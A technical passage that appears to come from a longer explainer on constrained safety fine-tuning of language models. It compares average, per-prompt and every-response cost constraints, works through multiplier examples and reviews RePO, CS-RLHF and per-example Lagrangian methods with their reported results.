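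Only the full answer to the harmful prompt is unsafe. For the benign prompt, the refusal scores as safer than the full answer, although both are well within the safe region.

With two responses that the reference model finds equally likely, the probability of the full answer is $\sigma$ of the difference between their values of $R - \lambda C$. This gives

$$p_{\text{benign}} = \sigma(2 - 3\lambda), \qquad p_{\text{harmful}} = \sigma(3 - 4\lambda).$$

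With no limit on cost, $\lambda = 0$ and the policy gives full answers 88.1% of the time to the benign prompt and 95.3% of the time to the harmful one. The mean costs of the two prompts are

$$\bar C_{\text{benign}} = -4 + 3p_{\text{benign}}, \qquad \bar C_{\text{harmful}} = -1 + 4p_{\text{harmful}},$$

and their average is 0.73, which breaks the constraint. To meet it, $\lambda$ has to rise until $3p_{\text{benign}} + 4p_{\text{harmful}} = 5$. That happens at $\lambda \approx 0.459$, where the full-answer rates are 65.1% and 76.2%.

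The constraint raises the refusal rate on the benign prompt from 12% to 35%, while the policy still answers the harmful prompt about three times in four. The mean cost is $-2.05$ on the benign prompt and $+2.05$ on the harmful one, so the average is zero, as required. $D(0.459)$ and the policy's objective both come to 1.698, which is consistent with strong duality.

So much of the adjustment falls on the benign prompt because refusing it lowers the average cost with less reward lost per point. Replacing a full answer with a refusal there gives up 2 points of reward and removes 3 points of cost, or 0.67 of reward per point of cost. On the harmful prompt, it gives up 3 points of reward and removes 4 points of cost, or 0.75 per point. Without the penalty for drift, the policy would make the whole adjustment on the benign prompt. As $\beta$ shrinks toward zero, the best policy under the average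 constraint approaches one that always answers the harmful prompt and answers the benign prompt a third of the time.

How the policy treats the harmful prompt also depends on the benign prompt's costs and on the mix of prompts. Suppose both responses to the benign prompt cost 2 points less, at $-3$ and $-6$. The unconstrained policy then has an average cost of $-0.27$, so the multiplier is zero and the rate of harmful answers goes back up to 95.3%. With the original costs, the multiplier is also zero whenever harmful prompts make up less than about 33% of the total. A training set of mostly benign prompts could therefore put no pressure on the policy to answer harmful prompts safely.

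Developers could respond by lowering the threshold on average cost. In this example, a threshold of $-1.62$ raises the multiplier to 1.02 and brings the harmful prompt's mean cost down to zero. But the same multiplier also applies to the benign prompt, which was never unsafe, and reduces its rate of full answers to 25%.

### A multiplier for each prompt

Under a per-prompt constraint, each prompt has its own limit and therefore its own multiplier $\lambda(x)$. The derivation is the same as before with $\lambda(x)$ in place of $\lambda$:

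$$\pi^\star(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)} \exp\!\left(\frac{R(y,x) - \lambda(x)\, C(y,x)}{\beta}\right).$$

The rule for finding the multiplier now applies to each prompt separately. If the unconstrained policy already has a mean cost of zero or less on a prompt, $\lambda(x) = 0$. Otherwise, $\lambda(x)$ rises until the mean cost is zero. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) derives a policy of this form for limits imposed at each step of generation. There too, the multiplier is zero when the limit is met with room to spare.

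For the benign prompt, the unconstrained policy has a mean cost of $-1.36$, so its multiplier is 0 and the rate of full answers stays at 88.1%. For the harmful prompt, a mean cost of zero requires $-1 + 4p = 0$, or $p = 25\%$. Setting $\sigma(3 - 4\lambda) = 0.25$ gives

$$\lambda = \frac{3 + \ln 3}{4} \approx 1.02.$$

The two prompts no longer affect each other. Making the benign answers safer, or more common, leaves both multipliers unchanged.

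A quarter of the responses to the harmful prompt are still unsafe, because three refusals at a cost of $-1$ each offset one full answer at a cost of 3.

Separate multipliers are also harder to estimate. Huang and colleagues estimate one multiplier from the pooled responses to all their prompts, whereas a separate multiplier for each prompt has to be estimated from that prompt's responses alone. If the reference model refused a harmful prompt once in 1,000 attempts, a sample of 128 responses would contain no refusal 88% of the time, and there would be no safe response to give more weight. Hounie and colleagues instead learn a multiplier for each training example while the model trains.

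### The price of stricter limits

A developer who wants fewer unsafe answers to the harmful prompt could add a per-prompt chance constraint of 1%. This doesn't affect the benign prompt, which has no unsafe responses. On the harmful prompt, with the 0/1 cost, the full-answer rate becomes $\sigma(3 - \lambda)$, which equals 1% at $\lambda = 3 + \ln 99 \approx 7.60$. This multiplier can't be compared with the earlier ones because it multiplies a different cost. The every-response constraint removes the harmful answer entirely.

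The objective, averaged over the two prompts, measures what each limit costs. On one prompt with a full-answer rate of $p$ and a reward of $r$ for the full answer, it is

$$rp - \big[p \ln(2p) + (1-p)\ln(2(1-p))\big],$$

where the bracket is the KL divergence from an even split.

| Constraint | Multiplier on harmful prompt | Full answers, benign | Full answers, harmful | Average objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
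| None | 0 | 88.1% | 95.3% | 1.89 |
| Average | 0.46 | 65.1% | 76.2% | 1.70 |
| Per-prompt | 1.02 | 88.1% | 25.0% | 1.03 |
| Per-prompt chance, 1% | 7.60 (on the 0/1 cost) | 88.1% | 1.0% | 0.41 |
| Every-response | No finite value | 88.1% | 0% | 0.37 |

Moving from the average constraint to the per-prompt one lowers the objective by 0.67. The whole loss comes from the harmful prompt, where the objective falls from 2.14 to 0.62. Most of that fall is lost reward for helping with the harmful request, which the developer did not want the model to do. The objective on the benign prompt rises from 1.26 to 1.43, so the overall drop does not reflect a loss to users with legitimate requests.

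The last step, from 1% to none, lowers the objective by only 0.04 because the reference model already refuses half the time. Under the every-response constraint, the best policy is the unconstrained best policy with the unsafe responses removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled. When a refusal is the only safe response and earns no reward, the objective on that prompt is $\beta \ln \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{refusal} \mid x)$. Here it is $\ln 0.5 = -0.69$. If the reference model refused only once in 1,000 times, it would be $-6.9$. How much the strict constraint lowers the objective on a prompt therefore depends heavily on whether the model could already answer it safely before safety training.

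### Why the every-response constraint needs an infinite multiplier

The formula for the best policy multiplies each reference probability by an exponential, and an exponential is never zero. If the reference model has any chance of giving the harmful answer, so does $\pi_\lambda$ for every finite $\lambda$. With the 0/1 cost, the rate of harmful answers is about 0.09% at $\lambda = 10$ and about 4 in 100 million at $\lambda = 20$. More generally, a limit of $\delta$ on the harmful prompt requires

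$$\lambda = 3 + \ln\frac{1-\delta}{\delta},$$

which grows without bound as $\delta$ approaches zero. Each tenfold reduction in the tolerated rate adds about 2.3 to the multiplier.

The problem is that the every-response constraint fails Slater's condition, which requires some policy to satisfy the constraint with room to spare. In the example, this constraint requires the probability of the harmful answer to be at most zero. A policy that always refuses meets that limit exactly, and no policy can do better because probabilities cannot be negative. The condition holds for the other three constraints, since always refusing gives a mean cost of $-4$ under the average constraint, a mean cost of $-1$ under the per-prompt constraint, and a probability of zero under the 1% chance constraint.

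Peng and colleagues argue in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* that strong duality is "very likely to fail" under strict constraints. The failure is milder in the two-prompt example, where the bound $D(\lambda)$ falls toward the true best objective, 0.37, as $\lambda$ grows, but no finite multiplier reaches it. An algorithm that raises the multiplier in proportion to the remaining violation would never stop raising it. Peng and colleagues accordingly use a penalty weight that never decreases, which they cap in practice.

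### What changes when prompts share parameters

The calculations so far let the policy treat each prompt independently. A real language model uses one set of parameters $\theta$ for every prompt, so an update that makes it refuse one request can also change its answers to others.

In an extreme case, the model cannot tell the two prompts apart and must give full answers to both at the same rate $p$. The average constraint requires $7p \le 5$, so the best rate is 71%. The average objective is then 1.69, almost the same as the 1.70 the policy achieved when it could treat the prompts separately. The per-prompt constraint requires $p \le 25\%$ because of the harmful prompt, so the benign prompt also gets full answers only a quarter of the time, and the average objective falls from 1.03 to 0.49.

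The harmful prompt also now needs a multiplier of 1.80 instead of 1.02, because the multiplier has to offset the pull toward full answers from both prompts. It can no longer be calculated from the harmful prompt's rewards and costs alone. Real models distinguish most harmful requests from benign ones, so they fall somewhere between this case and full independence. A strict limit on a harmful prompt can lower the reward on a harmless one more when the two look more alike.

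Shared parameters also undermine strong duality. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) explains that the objective is concave over the space of all policies, where the best policy has a formula, but is no longer concave in the parameters when policies are limited to those a given network can represent. Hounie and colleagues note that in that case, even with the best multipliers, the policy that optimizes the Lagrangian may be very different from the solution of the constrained problem.

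Suppose, for example, that training can reach only two policies. Policy A has an objective of 2 and a mean cost of 1, and Policy B has an objective of 0 and a mean cost of $-1$. Only B meets the constraint, so the best achievable objective is 0. With a multiplier of $\lambda$, A scores $2 - \lambda$ and B scores $\lambda$, and the higher score is an upper bound on the best achievable objective. The lowest such bound is 1, at $\lambda = 1$, where the two policies tie. Any smaller multiplier selects the unsafe policy. If training could also reach an even mixture of the two, with an objective of 1 and a mean cost of 0, the best achievable objective would equal the bound. Such mixtures are always available if every distribution over responses is allowed, but a network with a fixed set of parameters may not be able to represent them.

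## Does rectifying the cost stop safe answers from offsetting unsafe ones?

Rectifying the cost stops safe answers from offsetting unsafe ones only if it happens before the costs are averaged. Rectifying a cost means replacing any negative value with zero, so a safe response counts as zero however safe it is. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) presents Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), which rectifies the cost of each response and then takes the average. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues) proposes CS-RLHF, which takes the average first and then rectifies the result.

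### Rectifying before or after averaging

With $C^+ = \max(C, 0)$ for the rectified cost, $\lambda$ for the weight of the penalty and $d$ for the threshold, the two penalties are

$$\text{RePO:}\quad \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[C^+(y,x)\big], \qquad\qquad \text{CS-RLHF:}\quad \lambda\,\max\big(\mathbb{E}[C(y,x)] - d,\ 0\big).$$

The table applies both to a batch of four responses, one to each of four prompts, with $d = 0$ and $\lambda = 1$.

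| Batch | Costs | RePO penalty | CS-RLHF penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $-8, -4, 2, 6$ | 2 | 0 |
| One unsafe response gets much worse | $-8, -4, 2, 18$ | 5 | 2 |
| A safe response then gets safer | $-16, -4, 2, 18$ | 5 | 0 |
| Both unsafe responses become safe | $-8, -4, -1, -1$ | 0 | 0 |

At the starting point, half the responses are unsafe, but the batch's average cost is $-1$, so CS-RLHF applies no penalty. When one violation grows from 6 to 18, the average rises to 2 and CS-RLHF penalizes the batch. The policy can remove that penalty by lowering the cost of a safe response from $-8$ to $-16$, even if the violation stays at 18. The same change doesn't reduce the penalty under RePO, which reaches zero only when every response is safe.

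The methods also differ in which responses they train the policy to make safer while a penalty is active. In the second row, lowering any of the four costs by 1 lowers the CS-RLHF penalty by 0.25, so making a safe answer safer reduces the penalty as much as making an unsafe one less dangerous. Under RePO, the penalty falls only if the cost of at least one of the two unsafe responses falls.

By Jensen's inequality, the average of the rectified costs is never smaller than the rectified average cost. With a threshold of zero, the two are equal only when all the costs in the batch lie on the same side of zero, so that none offsets another.

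### RePO's equivalence theorem

RePO aims at the every-response constraint, which Peng and colleagues call the critical safety constraint. Their theorem states that maximizing reward under this constraint, less the penalty for drift, is equivalent to solving

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \Big\{-\mathbb{E}[R(y,x)] + \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[C^+(y,x)\big]\Big\}.$$

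A rectified cost is never negative, so its average is zero only if the policy has zero probability of giving a response with a cost above zero. The every-response constraint is therefore equivalent to $\mathbb{E}[C^+] = 0$, a condition on a single average.

The second step is to evaluate the inner maximum over $\lambda$. If $\mathbb{E}[C^+] = 0$, the last term is zero for every $\lambda$, so the maximum equals the ordinary objective. If $\mathbb{E}[C^+]$ is even slightly positive, raising $\lambda$ increases the expression without limit, so the maximum is infinite. A policy that minimizes this maximum must therefore satisfy the constraint and have the best objective among policies that do.

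This turns a condition on countless individual responses into one that an algorithm can estimate from a sample. But the theorem is less useful in practice than it seems, because a language model ordinarily gives every possible text some probability. If any text would score as unsafe, no setting of the parameters satisfies the constraint exactly. The inner maximum is then infinite for every policy, so the formula cannot rank them. RePO's results therefore depend on how it behaves with a finite $\lambda$.

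The limit on $\mathbb{E}[C^+]$ must also be zero to rule out unsafe responses. With a limit of 0.1, half the responses could have a cost of 0.2, or one in 100 could have a cost of 10. Entesari and Fazlyab prove that, for nonnegative quantities in general, a small mean does not prevent frequent violations.

### How RePO trains the policy

RePO builds on proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm that Safe RLHF also uses. PPO raises the probability of responses that did better than expected and clips each update to limit how much the policy changes at once. Two additional networks, called critics, predict reward and cost, and the *advantage* is the difference between the actual outcome and their prediction.

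The training loop Peng and colleagues describe runs as follows.

1. The policy answers a batch of prompts, and frozen reward and cost models score each response. The scores arrive at the last token, while the charge for drifting from the reference model applies at every token.
2. The algorithm divides the batch into safe responses, with $C \le 0$, and unsafe responses, with $C > 0$.
3. For a safe response, the objective is $L_r$, PPO's clipped reward objective. Cost plays no part.
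4. For an unsafe response, the objective is $(L_r - \lambda L_c)/(1+\lambda)$, where $L_c$ is the corresponding objective for cost.
5. The algorithm adds up all these objectives, divides by the batch size and updates the policy.
6. It raises the weight by the average rectified cost times a step size $\alpha$, up to a cap:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \min\Big\{\lambda_t + \frac{\alpha}{|B|}\sum_{(x,y)\in B} C^+(y,x),\ \lambda_{\max}\Big\}.$$

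7. It updates the two critics so that their predictions keep up with the new policy.

RePO divides the batch because unsafe responses can have negative cost advantages. For example, a response with a cost of 5 is unsafe, but its cost advantage is negative if the critic predicted 8. Setting negative advantages to zero would misclassify this response, so RePO uses the cost itself to decide which objective applies.

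Since $C^+$ is never negative, RePO's weight can only stay the same or rise. In Safe RLHF, the multiplier falls when the average cost is below the limit, which reduces the penalty on the remaining unsafe responses. A high weight does less harm in RePO than in Safe RLHF because it doesn't directly affect responses that are already safe.

The weight can rise quickly. For Alpaca-7B, Peng and colleagues started it at 1, with a step size of 0.1 and a cap of 15. The untrained model's mean cost on the test prompts was 6.24, and its mean rectified cost must be at least as high. At that level, each update would add at least 0.62 to the weight, which would reach its cap within 23 updates. The researchers introduced the cap because very fast growth made the weight hard to control.

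### What a finite weight allows

With a capped weight, the every-response constraint becomes a soft one, because the policy can accept a violation if the reward is high enough. Suppose that $\lambda$ has reached its cap and stays there. The best unrestricted policy then has the same form as under an average constraint, with the rectified cost in place of the cost:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(y,x) - \lambda_{\max}\, C^+(y,x)}{\beta}\right).$$

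Consider a prompt that the reference model refuses half the time. The refusal is safe and has a reward of 0, the full answer has a reward of 3 and a cost of $c$, and $\beta = 1$. The policy gives the full answer with probability $\sigma(3 - \lambda_{\max}c)$.

| Cost of the full answer | Probability at a cap of 15 | Probability at a cap of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | practically zero | practically zero |
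| 0.1 | 81.8% | 0.7% |

A clearly unsafe answer becomes very rare at either cap. An answer with a cost of 0.1 still appears at a cap of 15, because the penalty of 1.5 is smaller than the 3 points of reward. The cost model estimates that such an answer is about as likely to be safe as unsafe, so most of the answers the cap lets through will be borderline, unless a dangerous answer earns an exceptionally high reward.

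This calculation uses no other prompt, so the probabilities in the table would stay the same if the cost of answers to benign prompts fell from $-4$ to $-40$. In this sense, higher reward can still offset a violation, but extra safety in other answers cannot. RePO still uses one weight for all prompts, and the average treats ten responses with a cost of 1 the same as one response with a cost of 10.

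Besides the cap on $\lambda$, the algorithm's division by $1+\lambda$ also makes the constraint soft. In the theorem, the weight on the cost of unsafe responses can grow without limit relative to the weight on the reward of safe ones. In the algorithm, the cost of an unsafe response has a weight of $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, while the reward of a safe response keeps a weight of 1. Raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 15 therefore raises the weight on cost only from 0.50 to 0.94, and no value of $\lambda$ can bring it above 1. A larger $\lambda$ mainly reduces how much unsafe responses are rewarded for being helpful, since the weight on their reward falls from one half at the start to one sixteenth at the cap.

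Fixed scaling factors also affect the balance between reward and cost. In the Alpaca-7B run, Peng and colleagues multiplied the reward objective by 0.1 and left the cost objective unscaled, which favors safety by a factor of ten before $\lambda$ is applied.

### Training a model that is already safe on average

If compensation matters in practice, a method that limits the average cost should stop improving safety once that average is low enough, even if many responses are still unsafe. Peng and colleagues tested this with three sets of training prompts. The mean cost of Alpaca-7B's responses was above zero on the first set, close to zero on the second, and already below zero on the third, although nearly half the responses on the third set were unsafe. They trained the model on each set with Safe RLHF and with RePO, using five random seeds, and counted the unsafe responses in each batch of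 128.

On the set that was already safe on average, Safe RLHF did not improve safety further, while RePO steadily reduced the number of unsafe responses. In the last steps of training, about 43 of the 128 responses in each batch were unsafe under Safe RLHF, compared with only a few under RePO.

This comparison is the most direct evidence that compensation affects training, since both methods started from the same model and used the same prompts. But the cost model that guided the training was also used to count the unsafe responses, so the comparison shows success only by that model's standard.

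### Results on Alpaca-7B and Llama-3.2-3B

Peng and colleagues then compared finished models, including ones trained with Safe RLHF and SACPO. SACPO, introduced in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, trains directly on preference data and balances helpfulness and safety with a fixed setting. The February 2025 preprint reports the following results.

| Starting model | Method | Change in mean reward | Mean cost | Safe by the cost model | Safe by GPT-4 |
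|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| | Safe RLHF | $-0.71$ | $-12.50$ | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| | SACPO | $-0.19$ | $-8.32$ | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| | RePO | $+1.01$ | $-13.85$ | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| | Safe RLHF | $-1.20$ | $-6.92$ | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| | SACPO | $+2.90$ | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| | RePO | $+0.16$ | $-12.43$ | 91.5% | 68.6% |

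On Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF and RePO ended with similar mean costs, but 9.4% of responses were unsafe with Safe RLHF and 3.9% with RePO. Safe answers offset unsafe ones even more clearly in the Llama-3.2-3B model trained with Safe RLHF. Its mean cost of $-6.92$ was well below the limit of zero, yet almost a quarter of its responses were unsafe.

RePO also reached the lowest mean cost on both models, although its penalty does not reward costs below zero. A likely reason is that a policy trained to produce fewer unsafe answers produces more refusals, which the cost model scores far below zero.

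The Alpaca-7B comparison does not isolate the effect of rectification. Peng and colleagues trained only the RePO model and downloaded the other two, which other teams had trained with their own data and settings. The Safe RLHF model was version 1.0, from the first of three training rounds by Dai and colleagues, so it lacks the stricter threshold and additional prompts of the later rounds. Peng and colleagues describe the comparison with Safe RLHF as an ablation, but an ablation changes only one component.

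The Llama-3.2-3B comparison is closer to a controlled one, because the researchers trained all the models. The RePO and Safe RLHF runs used the same reward and cost models, the same penalty for drift and the same range for $\lambda$, from 1 to 80. But RePO's learning rate was 2.5 times as high, so its policy could move further from its starting point in the same number of steps. The lower bound of 1 on $\lambda$ also kept some penalty on cost in the Safe RLHF run after the average had met the limit. Without that bound, the Safe RLHF model would probably have been less safe. SACPO did not meet the average limit on this model, so its result can't be used to judge whether safe answers offset unsafe ones.

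GPT-4o, a version of GPT-4, judged responses to 100 prompts from the same dataset as the training prompts and to four other collections, covering physical safety, hate speech, controversial topics and malicious instructions. These four collections explain much of the gap between the 96% of responses rated safe by the cost model and the 72% rated safe by GPT-4. On the prompts from the training dataset, GPT-4o rated 94% of the Alpaca-7B RePO model's responses safe, against 81% for Safe RLHF. On the physical safety prompts, such as one about holding soda in the mouth to clean teeth, the figures were 49% and 22%. RePO did better than Safe RLHF in every collection. SACPO beat RePO only on the 40 prompts about controversial topics, with 80.5% against 67.5%.

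GPT-4o also compared pairs of responses and preferred RePO to Safe RLHF on most collections. On the familiar prompts, however, the two Llama-3.2-3B models each won 42% of the comparisons. GPT-4o was told to rate harmlessness, helpfulness and level of detail, which may have favored long answers. When asked for a baseball player's home address, the Alpaca-7B model trained with Safe RLHF refused in one sentence, while the RePO model refused in a long paragraph that ended with a notice that a machine-learning model had written the text.

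In theory, RePO should cause fewer unnecessary refusals of harmless requests than an average constraint does, because it puts no pressure on safe answers. Peng and colleagues did not test this prediction. They used prompts designed to draw unsafe answers, where such a gain would hardly show. The rise in mean reward suggests that RePO did not teach the models to refuse everything, but the scores came from the same reward model that guided the training.

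### CS-RLHF and exact penalties

CS-RLHF keeps the average constraint and changes the way training enforces it. Pandit and colleagues object that the adaptive multiplier in Safe RLHF needs continual adjustment and guarantees safety only on average over the course of training, not for the final model. They replace it with a fixed weight and maximize

$$J_R(\theta) - \lambda \max\big(J_C(\theta), 0\big), \qquad J_C(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[C(y,x)] - d,$$

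together with the usual charge for drift. The penalty switches off as soon as the mean cost falls to the threshold.

This is an application of *exact penalties*. A penalty is exact if some finite weight gives the same solution as the constraint itself. For the average constraint, any weight at or above the best multiplier $\lambda^\star$ is enough whenever strong duality holds. To see why, let $J$ be the objective including the charge for drift and let $J^\star$ be its best value under the constraint. For every policy and every $\lambda \ge \lambda^\star$,

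$$J - \lambda \max(J_C, 0)\ \le\ J - \lambda^\star J_C\ \le\ J^\star.$$

The left-hand inequality holds because $\lambda \max(J_C,0)$ is never smaller than $\lambda^\star J_C$, and the right-hand one follows from strong duality. The best policy that satisfies the constraint has zero penalty and reaches $J^\star$, so no policy can do better.

In practice, the rectified penalty does not need a precise weight. If a developer sets the weight too high in an ordinary penalty, $J - \lambda J_C$, the policy keeps reducing cost long after it has met the limit. The rectified penalty does not have this effect, so a developer can choose a high weight and keep it fixed.

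For the same reason, CS-RLHF's objective allows as much safety compensation as the average constraint does. In the earlier example with a benign and a harmful prompt, any weight above the best multiplier of 0.46 gives exactly the same policy as the average constraint.

RePO's penalty is not exact in this sense, because enforcing the constraint on every response requires an infinite weight when the objective also penalizes drift. Without the drift penalty, a finite weight $\lambda$ would be enough if, for every unsafe response, $\lambda$ times its cost exceeded its reward advantage over the best safe response.

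### What CS-RLHF's theorem guarantees

Pandit and colleagues give a guarantee for rewards between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$. If $\lambda \ge R_{\max}/\epsilon$, the policy that maximizes the penalized objective has at least as much reward as the best policy under the average constraint, and its mean cost exceeds the threshold by at most $\epsilon$.

The claim about reward follows because the constrained policy incurs no penalty. If the penalized policy had less reward, the constrained policy would have a higher objective. For the claim about cost, suppose the violation were larger than $\epsilon$. The penalty would then exceed $R_{\max}$, and the objective would be negative. By this argument, the constrained policy has an objective of at least zero, so its objective would again be higher.

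That last step holds only if the constrained policy's mean reward is not negative, which the theorem does not assume. Suppose $R_{\max} = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, so $\lambda = 10$. A safe response has a reward of $-1$ and a cost exactly at the threshold, and an unsafe one has a reward of 1 and a cost 0.15 above it. Always giving the safe response scores $-1$, while always giving the unsafe one scores $1 - 1.5 = -0.5$, so the unsafe policy scores higher even though its violation exceeds $\epsilon$. Two policies can differ in mean reward by at most $2R_{\max}$, so doubling the required weight to $2R_{\max}/\epsilon$ restores the guarantee.

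Even with this correction, the guarantee may be too loose to matter at the weight of 20 that Pandit and colleagues used. Their cost model gives each response a probability of being unsafe. With a threshold of 0.5, the mean cost can't exceed the threshold by more than 0.5, so a bound of $2R_{\max}/20$ adds information only if $R_{\max}$ is below 5. They did not use $R_{\max}$ to choose the weight and rely on experiments to show that a moderate value works. The theorem also describes the best possible policy, which training may not find.

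The threshold is ambiguous because the training settings list it as $-0.4$ and $-0.5$, but a mean of probabilities cannot be negative. If the sign follows Safe RLHF's convention, in which $d$ is added to the cost, the limits are 0.4 and 0.5. This fits the rest of the paper, which treats scores below 0.5 as safe. If the settings follow the formula as written, the penalty is always active, so the method amounts to a fixed-weight penalty on cost.

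Keeping costs between 0 and 1 reduces how much safe answers can offset unsafe ones, because no refusal can score $-10$ and cancel out several violations. But under a limit of 0.5, a batch in which half the responses are certainly unsafe and half certainly safe still incurs no penalty, because its average cost is 0.5.

Batch size also matters because CS-RLHF estimates the mean cost separately for each batch, so safe responses can offset unsafe ones only within the same batch. Suppose half of all responses cost 1, half cost 0, and the limit is 0.5. With one response per batch, the average penalty (before multiplying by $\lambda$) would be 0.25, the same as for rectifying each response. With four responses per batch, the number on each graphics processor in these experiments, it would be 0.094, and with very large batches it would approach zero. The algorithm may therefore allow less offsetting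 than the formula does, but only because the batches are small.

### How well CS-RLHF performs

Pandit and colleagues changed the cost model as well as the objective, and tested each change alone and both together. They used prompts from their own collection and the 200 prompts in JailbreakBench, a public test of attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Human evaluators judged one response to each prompt.

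| Cost model | Objective | Safe, own prompts | Safe, JailbreakBench | Safe and helpful, JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Adaptive multiplier | 64.0% | 57.0% | 47.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Rectified average | 70.3% | 67.5% | 62.5% |
| CS-RLHF | Adaptive multiplier | 75.3% | 71.0% | 64.5% |
| CS-RLHF | Rectified average | 93.6% | 91.5% | 85.5% |

With the original cost model, the new objective raised safety by 6 points on one set of prompts and by 10 or 11 on the other. With the new cost model, it raised safety by 18 points on the first set and by 20 or 21 on the second. WildGuard, a separate safety classifier, gave similar results on JailbreakBench, where it classified 53.0% of responses as safe for the original combination and 93.5% for the complete method.

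In a larger comparison on 1,172 prompts, human judges preferred CS-RLHF to Safe RLHF in 59.5% of cases for harmlessness and 54.4% for helpfulness, counting ties as half. Against SACPO, CS-RLHF scored 51.9% for harmlessness and 60.0% for helpfulness.

These gains show that a constraint on an average can make a model much safer when combined with a better cost model and a firmer penalty. They provide no evidence that CS-RLHF stops safe answers from offsetting unsafe ones, since both objectives in the table limit an average. The new objective's improvement may come from the fixed weight of 20 rather than from rectification. When Pandit and colleagues let the weight vary between 3 and 10, many responses to jailbreak prompts remained unsafe. With a fixed weight of 30, all responses fell within the safe region, but the model became much less helpful.

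Both CS-RLHF's evaluation and RePO's use a single response per prompt, so they cannot reveal prompts on which the model fails only occasionally.

### Is a limit on every response brittle?

Pandit and colleagues chose the average deliberately. They argue that enforcing safety for each sample would require a worst-case constraint over all possible responses and lead to "brittle max-violation optimization". The concern is reasonable if the penalty depends on the single largest violation. Each update would then depend on one response, training might never sample the worst response, and a cost model error on one strange text could determine the update's direction.

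RePO shows that a constraint can cover every response without using the maximum cost. The conditions $\mathbb{E}[C^+] = 0$ and $\max C \le 0$ rule out the same responses, but they produce different training signals. Every unsafe response in the batch contributes to the average rectified cost in proportion to its severity, and a single wrong score changes the average little. In the runs with five random seeds, the number of unsafe responses fell steadily, which is evidence against brittle optimization.

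Pandit and colleagues use such a penalty when they select among finished responses. They generate several candidates and pick the one with the highest $R - \lambda\max(C - d, 0)$, which rectifies the cost of each response separately. They use Jensen's inequality to justify this rule as a more conservative version of their training objective. Their method shows that a penalty on each sample need not involve a search over all responses, but it does not settle the question, because choosing among ten candidates is easier than training a policy.

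*Every Sample Counts* provides some independent evidence from supervised fine-tuning. Hounie and colleagues penalize each training example's squared violation and give each example its own multiplier. They found that the method reduced the largest violations while mostly preserving performance, and that the strength of the squared penalty had relatively little effect on performance. They also warn that limits on individual examples can be too restrictive when the data contain outliers.

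RePO's settings suggest that it needs careful adjustment. Peng and colleagues used a cap of 15 for one model and 80 for the other, halved the scale of the reward for the smaller model, and changed the learning rate and the step size for $\lambda$ between the two. They do not report how the results vary with these choices, so the stable curves may depend on them.

Errors in the cost model are a more serious problem. When a limit applies to the average cost, other responses can offset a safe one that the model wrongly scores at 2, and errors in opposite directions partly cancel. RePO penalizes every such response, regardless of the other scores. It also treats an unsafe response that the model wrongly scores below zero as safe, so it rewards the response's helpfulness without penalty. Pandit and colleagues found that the Safe RLHF cost model labelled most of the safe responses in one test as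 unsafe. A policy trained with RePO on such scores would learn to avoid harmless answers, yet the share of responses that the cost model labels safe would still rise.

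## Can every training prompt have its own constraint?

Developers can give every training prompt its own constraint with little extra computation. Hounie and colleagues fine-tuned small language models with a separate limit and a separate multiplier for each training example. On the hardest test examples, their models broke the limits by much less than models trained with a limit on the average. But the method guarantees nothing for new prompts, and the experiments leave some doubt about how much the separate multipliers contributed.

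### Refusal limits for safe and unsafe prompts

The method uses supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on fixed target texts. The model generates no responses during training, so there is no cost model to score them. In the safety task, the target is a standard refusal $y_r$, which the policy must make likely on every unsafe prompt and unlikely on every safe one:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_H}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \begin{cases} \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x) \ge \varepsilon_U & \text{for every unsafe } x,\\ \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x) \le \varepsilon_H & \text{for every safe } x. \end{cases}$$

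The reference model is helpful but has no safety training, and $D_H$ is a set of ordinary instructions. The policy should therefore stay close to the reference model on these instructions while refusing unsafe ones. The second limit is there because safety training often makes models also refuse harmless requests.

If $\varepsilon_U$ were 99%, the first limit would imply a per-prompt chance constraint of 1%, because at most 1% of the probability would be left for unsafe answers. The limits in the experiments are weaker because, for numerical stability, they apply to the average log-probability per token, with thresholds such as $-0.24$. A ten-token refusal can meet that threshold with a total probability of only $e^{-2.4}$, or about 9%. The other 91% may go to other refusals or to harmful answers.

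### A multiplier for each example

Let $v_i$ be the amount by which the model breaks the limit on example $i$, with a negative value if there is room to spare, and let $\ell_i$ be the loss that training should minimize. With $N$ examples, the ordinary Lagrangian is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\ell_i(\theta) + \lambda_i\, v_i(\theta)\big].$$

An average constraint is the special case where all the multipliers $\lambda_i$ are equal. With separate multipliers, training can raise the weight on an example that still violates its constraint without raising it on the others.

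*Certifiable Safe RLHF* describes tuning a multiplier for each prompt as "tedious". In the method of Hounie and colleagues, the training algorithm adjusts each multiplier based on the violations observed during training, so no one has to tune them by hand.

### The augmented Lagrangian

A language model's loss is not convex in its parameters, so even the best ordinary multipliers may select the wrong policy, as in the earlier example with two reachable policies.

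The *augmented Lagrangian* corrects this by adding a squared penalty. It replaces $\lambda_i v_i$ with

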